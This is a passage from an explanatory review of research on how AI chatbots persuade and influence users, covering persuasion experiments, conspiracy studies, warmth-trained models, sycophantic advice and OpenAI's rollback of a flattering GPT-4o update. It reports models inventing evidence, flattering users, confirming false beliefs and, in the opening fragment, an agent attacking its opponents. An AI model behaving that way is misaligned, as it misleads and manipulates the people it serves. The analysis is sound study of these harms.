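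If the operator told the agent to go after people who stood in its way, the operator would be responsible for the attack and the model would be a capable tool, much as GPT-4o was when it carried out the hidden aims in the study by Shen and colleagues. If the operator told it only to be outspoken and never back down, the operator would be responsible for the combative character, and the model for the choice of target and method. This would resemble the fine-tuned Qwen model, whose trainers wanted arguments and got some they would never have asked for. The agent's attack would be good evidence for the first position only if the instructions were about something harmless, such as contributing useful code, and did nothing to encourage a fight.

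Even then, one incident could be a fluke. A researcher could check by giving the same model the same provocation many times, with and without the operator's text, and counting the attacks. If the attacks stopped without the text, the operator's wording would be the better explanation, but if they continued, the developer's training of the model would be.

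## What changes people's beliefs: information, charm or the size of the model?

Experiments that tell a model to persuade are a good way to find out what makes its arguments work, because researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model's training or its instructions, and see how far people's opinions move. These experiments can't show how often the model would argue unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of them in their 2025 study of political persuasion, later published in *Science*.

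Between December 2024 and May 2025, researchers paid British adults to chat with a model about one of 707 political statements. Participants could stop after two exchanges or continue for up to ten, and the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

The chat format made GPT-4.5 more persuasive. Reading a 200-word message it wrote moved people's beliefs by 6.9 percentage points, and talking to it moved them by 3.6 points more.

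### Ten times the computation, or different post-training

The researchers measured a model's size by the amount of computation used to pre-train it, which grows with the number of weights and the quantity of text. Across 17 models, ten times more computation added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect. A hundred times more would add 3.19 points to the strongest models' typical effect of 10.6.

Size had the clearest effect among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among them, each tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, a tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of size.

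The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, apparently because of new post-training. That is more than the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although outside estimates suggest that each of those models used at least five times as much computation.

This comparison somewhat favors post-training, because 3.50 is the gap between one pair of models, while 1.59 is an average over many. The models were the strongest of spring 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. A later model could differ in both size and training, so the figures are better evidence of which factors matter for persuasion than of how persuasive today's chatbots are.

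### How a reward model chose the replies

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They first trained two open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added 0.26 points to the models' persuasive effect, too little to distinguish from chance.

Choosing among replies worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 GPT-4o conversations in which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. It learned to predict that movement from the conversation so far. At each turn, this reward model picked, from at least 12 candidates, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

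Suppose a participant is discussing the statement "Someone unhappy at work should resign even without another job", and writes that she couldn't pay her rent if she resigned. One candidate reply sympathises, and the reward model predicts that it would leave her at 44 on the agreement scale. Another tells a story about a friend who resigned, and its predicted score is 46. A third gives figures on how quickly people in her field find work, and its predicted score is 51. She receives the third because its score is the highest, whether or not its figures are right.

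The gain depends on how widely the candidates' scores spread, which the standard deviation measures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best reply therefore gains about 1.6 points if the standard deviation is 1 point, but only about 0.5 if it is 0.3. Errors in the reward model's predictions reduce the gain.

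The researchers suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. This may explain why the method added 2.32 points for the open models but only 0.63 for models that companies had already post-trained.

Personalisation had a small effect. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also details such as age and party. Across all their methods, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Even models without a profile could read and answer the participant's messages, so the figure measures only what the profile added. It also measures how much models persuaded people, whereas the Meta study of personalisation measured how readily chatbots gave in to them.

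### Facts against other techniques

The most effective of the eight instructions the researchers tried was to use facts and evidence. It beat a plain instruction to persuade by about 2.3 points. Two techniques that depend more on understanding the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing fits the argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views and paying attention to them.

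The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more of these claims tended to produce larger effects, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models that companies had post-trained, it accounted for 75%.

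Claim counts explain the reward model's success less well. Using it with the open models added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps a better choice of facts or better timing.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

A model with web search rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But accuracy tended to fall in the conditions that made models more persuasive. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share by 2.2 points.

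The instruction to use facts also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, a participant would hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 8, but also about 9 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

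One explanation is that a model soon uses up the best evidence for a position and, if it must keep producing facts, turns to doubtful statistics and inaccurate accounts of studies. The reward model didn't correct this because it scored replies only by how much they would change the participant's beliefs.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little support for the idea that falsehoods are what persuade people, although a model that is free to invent evidence can invent exactly what it needs. Llama 3.1 405B became no more persuasive when they told it to use made-up information. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either. The test with Llama was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

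### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

If information is what persuades, competitive debaters should be hard to beat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations held between October 2025 and May 2026. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all told to use facts in the tests of opinion change. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

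The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the political issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, but AI moved people by 4.6 points more. No individual among the debaters or two groups of ordinary people had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them.

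The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. The researchers therefore told some of the models to write about as much as a debater, and delayed their replies to roughly match a debater's speed. These models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

The restrictions also cut the number of claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much. This fits the idea that AI's advantage came mainly from the volume of information. But the experiment changed the length and speed of replies together, so it can't show which mattered more. It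 also can't show whether long, instant replies persuade partly because people have less chance to think of objections.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion here either. The coaching figures imply that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded people as well as the slowed AI did with 12. They may have chosen better points or used each one more effectively. The interface may also have limited them, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

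When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### Conspiracy theories as a test of facts

Conspiracy beliefs are a harder test, because an influential theory holds that people hold them to meet psychological needs and so resist counterevidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed the evidence with 2,190 believers. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

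*Just the facts* tested eight versions of such conversations with 1,297 people to find out why. GPT-4 still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when it kept its explanations short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without counterevidence. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes further research in which the effect did not depend on people recognising their partner as an AI. These results are strong evidence that the change in belief came mostly from facts, since a friendly and fluent model had no measurable effect without them.

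The psychologist Robbie Sutton agrees that the 2024 result is important but doesn't think it refutes the older theory. He told Science News that a conspiracy theory is like junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, and whatever need had led them to it remained. If he is right, there is a limit to what facts can achieve, but his objection doesn't provide a better explanation of why belief fell. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, as long as it relates to what people actually believe.

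Information doesn't have to be true to change people's beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Standard GPT-4o, when allowed to lie, lowered belief by 12.9 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when told to argue for it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away had similar effects to the standard one in both directions.

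When the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell sharply, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed about the same. This was partly because the model sometimes looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so checking each claim separately would not catch every deception.

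The choice of model also mattered. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were allowed to invent evidence for a conspiracy theory, they raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Every model had the same instructions, so the difference came from what the companies had built in, though outsiders can't tell how much of that was in the weights. The experiment shows that a company can make a model resist instructions to mislead.

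### Can a chatbot's personality persuade?

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's manner while keeping its purpose the same. GPT-4o asked 360 people to support an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight possible personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. After a three-minute chat, each person decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

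Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. The pessimistic versions tended to raise slightly more than the optimistic ones, although people trusted them less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them. This suggests that pleasing people is not the way to persuade them.

People who trusted the chatbot more gave about €0.97 more for each extra point on the trust scale. This doesn't establish that charm increased donations, because the researchers didn't assign levels of trust at random. Someone who already wanted to help animals could easily have trusted a chatbot that asked for their support.

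The study could detect only fairly large differences, and some of the chatbots' personalities were hard to recognise. In a separate check, only about a quarter of people noticed that the optimistic, submissive chatbots were submissive. Every group also had a persuasive conversation, so the study can't show whether the chatbots raised donations at all.

Comparing facts with moral reframing and deep canvassing is a poor test of charm, because a model can use those techniques coldly, and a model told to give facts can present them warmly. All the commercial chatbots in these experiments also had the manner their makers had trained into them. The results therefore show that adding facts helps more than adding certain persuasive techniques. They leave open how well a cold model would do with the same facts, and how warmth affects people who talk to a chatbot for months.

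### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

Facts lose their advantage when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on another website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

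The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions didn't predict the effect on signing. But a weak relationship would have been hard to detect, because there were only eight strategies and their effects on signing were all fairly similar.

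The researchers offer a plausible explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who already did. Information can persuade a doubter, but a supporter who hasn't acted needs prompting. The tired woman already wanted to resign, so the draft letter may have influenced her more than any other part of the reply, even though it contained no argument.

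In the last experiment of their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new bonus and found no remaining effect of either.

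The AI in this experiment also used information, because it was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. But people rated it above the canvassers on almost everything, including empathy and how enjoyable it was to talk to. The researchers didn't limit its length or speed this time. The result shows that AI can outdo experienced fundraisers in text, but it doesn't show whether facts, charm or the amount it wrote made the difference.

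### From a paid survey to ordinary life

These experiments probably overstate what one conversation does in ordinary life. The participants were paid to take part, while someone at home can close the app or change the subject. People who don't care about politics may never have a nine-minute conversation about it. The conversations were also all in text, where a chatbot benefits most from writing instantly. A canvasser can use tone of voice and facial expressions, and a friend can draw on years of trust.

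In the large experiments, the researchers also told the models which side to argue. A chatbot without that instruction may present both sides, and the effects of the facts for each side could cancel out. But people return to chatbots many times, and none of these studies measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Which layer deserves the credit?

The table shows which layer each change belongs to. The first six rows come from the 2025 experiments and the last from the comparison with debaters.

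| Change | Added effect, in points | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | 1.59 | Pre-training |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | Post-training |
| A reward model picks the best reply from an open model | 2.32 | Product, since the weights stay the same |
| An instruction to use facts | 2.29 | Product (system prompt) |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | Mostly product |
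| A conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 | Product (interface) |
| Normal AI length and speed instead of human length and speed | 4.2 | Product (settings) |

Most of the larger effects come from the product or from post-training, which supports the view that companies are responsible. A company writes the instructions, pays for the post-training and sets the length and speed of the replies. When the researchers held the AI to human limits on length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, even though the model's weights had not changed.

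People who regard the model as an influence in its own right can answer that settings only bring out what the weights already contain. A reply of 294 words persuades because the model can fill it with relevant claims, and it learned most of that material in pre-training. A model that knew nothing about British politics would not be much more persuasive if it wrote more. The 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o also comes from the weights, so it would carry over to any product that used them.

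The same 3.50 points are consistent with the view that persuasive style is a by-product of training. Nothing in the experiments suggests that OpenAI meant to make GPT-4o better at winning political arguments. A model could become more persuasive by accident if it learns to give fuller, more confident answers because raters like them. This version of GPT-4o dates from 27 March 2025, and Lopez suspects that an update that day set off the wave of "awakened" personas. Two unexpected effects from one version would fit an accident in training, though the shared date is only suggestive.

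The effects of the model and the product built around it can't simply be added together, because each depends on the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts helped the March version of GPT-4o more than the August version. As an invented example, suppose an older model moves people by 8 points with a plain instruction and 9 with an instruction to use facts, while a newer model moves them by 10 and 15. Going from the weakest combination to the strongest adds 7 points. If a company changes the model first, the model seems to add 2 points and the instruction 5, but if it changes the instruction first, the instruction seems to add 1 point and the model 6. Both calculations are correct, so neither the model nor the instruction accounts for a fixed share of the gain.

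## What warmth and flattery do to users' feelings and judgement

Most persuasion experiments measure an opinion before and after a single conversation, and facts accounted for much of the change they found. Effects on feelings have to be studied separately, because a person can change their mind about a policy in nine minutes, but it takes weeks of use to start missing a chatbot or relying on it for decisions. The causes may also differ, since a chatbot that offers few facts can still be pleasant company.

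If heavy chatbot users are unhappy or dependent, someone may have chosen a harmful setting, or the model's ordinary manner may do harm. Or unhappy people may use chatbots more, in which case neither the model nor its maker need have caused the unhappiness.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

The best way to separate these explanations is to assign people at random to chatbots that differ only in manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They steered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, a technique that Chang and colleagues also tried, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and disclosed more about themselves as the weeks passed.

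For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and grown to like the cold ones. They never found the friendly versions more helpful.

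The results for attachment were different. Over the month, people with friendly versions reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and felt 10.3 points better understood. By the end, they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The sadness grew over the four weeks, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The sense of being understood declined over the same period.

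Friendliness slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month it had made no detectable difference to their loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less, which also occurs in addiction. They sorted participants by whether each feeling had risen or fallen, and 23.0% fit the pattern. They estimate that one more person fit it for every 23 who had a friendly version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. When people also discussed personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11. Even a small rise in wanting and a small fall in liking could put someone in this group, so being in it is not a diagnosis of dependence.

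The extra attachment came from a setting that a model's operator can change, but ordinary chatbots aren't far from the setting that had the greatest effect. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and fell at the highest level, perhaps because people found it excessive. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the median for those released in 2025 was 0.28.

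Memory, which is part of the product layer, had little effect on attachment. People could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but they didn't like it more when it did. They even found friendly versions without memory more personalised than cold ones. In this trial, the model's manner mattered more than memory, a feature that companies advertise.

### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

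A widely cited trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI produced a less clear result. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They used system prompts to make one voice neutral and the other engaging.

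People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants decided for themselves how long to keep chatting, and their average daily use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot does no harm. Suppose 20 lonely people use a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, 80 contented people use it for 4 minutes, and it has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The heavy users will still be lonelier at the end of the month because they were lonelier at the start.

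Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, so initial loneliness can't fully explain why people who talked to the chatbot more ended up lonelier. But someone who went through a break-up in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, with a coefficient of 0.88, while the coefficients for the kind of voice and the topic were no larger than 0.04.

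The effects of the assigned settings were small and mixed. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. However, the engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so the adjustment may hide one way a voice could do harm. People assigned to talk about personal matters were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics.

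Loneliness fell slightly on average during the month. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused the drop.

A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, so an average over all users could miss serious harm to a few. In Kirk and colleagues' pre-trial survey of their participants, a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. People who already used AI heavily were 11 times more likely to have sought such conversations.

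Random assignment makes it likely that a friendly manner causes some attachment to a chatbot. The link between heavy use and loneliness may be due in good part to who chooses to use chatbots heavily, and the trial that varied friendliness at random found no effect on loneliness. But a few minutes of use a day for a month is weak evidence about the effects on people who spend their evenings with a chatbot.

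### Advice that takes the user's side

Flattery can affect users' judgement much faster than friendliness creates attachment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that, overall, 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

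The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn live chat. They then wrote a letter to the other person, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026).

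| Experiment | People | What else the researchers varied | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | Nothing | 25% higher | 10% lower |

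The live chat is the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. On seven-point scales, people were about 1 point more certain and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends after talking to a flattering chatbot than after talking to a critical one. The researchers asked people what they intended to do but did not check whether anyone apologised. They also made no comparison with having no chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves, which could be good or bad depending on who was right.

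Tone and source made no significant difference. Suppose the tired woman who wants to resign has shouted at a colleague and asks a chatbot whether to apologise. On these results, whether it tells her she was right matters much more than how warmly it does so. Making the chatbot sound more robotic would not solve the problem, and neither would labelling its reply as AI-written. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. If so, knowing about flattery in general is not enough to protect them from it.

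One possible explanation is that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, as an exploratory analysis in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint found. A user who hears only about their own feelings has less reason to apologise, even if everything the chatbot says is true.

The effects in the live chat came from a difference the researchers had created, but the flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so this is the clearest evidence here of harm from chatbots' ordinary manner. The researchers assigned users to chatbots at random, so selection can't easily explain the effects, which remained after controlling for personality, age and attitudes to AI. The critical version also shows that a developer can build a chatbot that behaves differently.

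### What it costs to train a model to be warm

Even if tone by itself does so little to people's judgement, making a chatbot warmer may not be safe, because training a model to sound warm can also change what it tells people. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

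The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the test. Training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. Some warm models also became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The warm models fell further behind the original models in some kinds of conversation. The gap was 11.9 points when a user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that London is the capital of France. People might particularly want a warm reply in these situations. Someone who feels low and has misunderstood a medical symptom could easily write a message that combines both.

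Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard knowledge and mathematics tests, and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training had not generally damaged them. Their shorter replies accounted for little of the difference. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. This is strong evidence that the warm style was responsible.

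Warmth can come from a model's training or from a system prompt. A system prompt asking for warmth also made two of the models less accurate, though less consistently than training for warmth did.

The study does not show that warmth and accuracy must conflict. The researchers trained for warmth alone, while a commercial developer could reward warm replies only when they are also correct. They tested the models on set questions, not with real users, so they measured the loss of accuracy but not any harm that followed. The study does explain how a company could ask only for a kinder tone and get a model that agrees more with false beliefs.

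### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones instead of reading them themselves.

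They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It could replace their moral judgement, such as when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict. Or it could take over their actions, such as when a user sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it. The draft letter to the tired woman's employer would be a mild example if she had already made up her mind, and a worse one if she had left the decision to the chatbot.

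Severe potential to distort beliefs was more common than severe potential for the other two kinds of harm, but it appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

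The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic action in 0.018%. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates probably miss many cases, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

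The false belief usually came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Users also commonly asked for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and seldom objected to what they got. The harm seems to depend on both how the model ordinarily behaves and who is using it. Severe signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The risk of distortion was higher when users were more vulnerable or more attached to the chatbot. Users weren't assigned to different models, so the study can't show how much each factor contributed.

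The classification is also approximate. Over 95% of the model's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The study covers only Anthropic's chatbot, so the rates may be quite different for other chatbots.

### What a company learns from ratings

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

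A company that optimises such ratings therefore risks rewarding replies that make users' judgement worse. The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. If a company had tested Kirk and colleagues' friendly and cold versions, it would have seen an 11-point advantage in engagement for friendliness after a day, but only 4 points after a month. It could not have learned from either figure that users were growing more attached without feeling any better.

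The pressure can be weaker than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies made little difference to how often such answers were chosen, so it neither favoured the answers users seemed to prefer nor screened them out.

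Which raters a company uses also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose Meta study found only a slight average preference for inappropriate agreement, compared low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. Among people voting on replies to their own messages in Chatbot Arena, the preference for more agreeable replies grew from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. Among the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. A company that relies on its own users' votes may therefore get the most biased feedback on high-stakes conversations.

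Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, go further and attribute chatbots' excessive validation to design choices that maximise engagement, rather than to anything inherent in the models. They are right that a chatbot's manner can be changed, as the cold and critical versions in these experiments show. But the experiments tested how that manner affects people, not why a company chose it. The tendency to side with users also doesn't depend on one company's app, since seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested had open weights.

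Asking for ratings later would help with some of these harms. In the thumbs data, conversations in which users had acted against their own values or judgement received fewer thumbs-up than average, often because the users already regretted it. A company that asked people a week later whether the advice had turned out well might learn about more such cases. It would learn much less about false beliefs, because most users who had adopted one showed no sign of realising that anything was wrong, and their conversations still got more thumbs-up than average.

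## Do companies choose the persuasive style, and does it pay?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. The company published two accounts of what happened, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how the chatbot got this style.

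### How the flattery got in

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, describes how the company prepared its updates. Engineers tested many small changes to post-training separately and then combined them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each reply on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked it. The weight given to each signal affected how the model behaved.

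The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose the tired woman who wants to resign could get either a frank reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.66. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though both signals' scores for each reply stayed the same.

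OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It also says the update was meant to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". So OpenAI was deliberately working on the chatbot's manner, even if it wasn't trying to make it sycophantic.

It is less clear how new this use of thumbs ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had collected the ratings for years but apparently never used them this way before. But OpenAI's first account treats training on such ratings as normal practice. Willison also suspected that ChatGPT's memory contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made it worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta study's later results on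 user profiles make his suspicion look reasonable.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users who had the new version with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it feels, said its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI says it had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong.

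*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced systematic measurement of usage in early 2023, despite resistance from some researchers who did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success.

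The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and no one wrote it into a test report. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the launch could have known that HH was sycophantic, not just that something felt odd.

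OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about its flattery. When one jokingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company made a quick fix in the product layer, changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began replacing the model's weights with those of the previous version, which took about a day.

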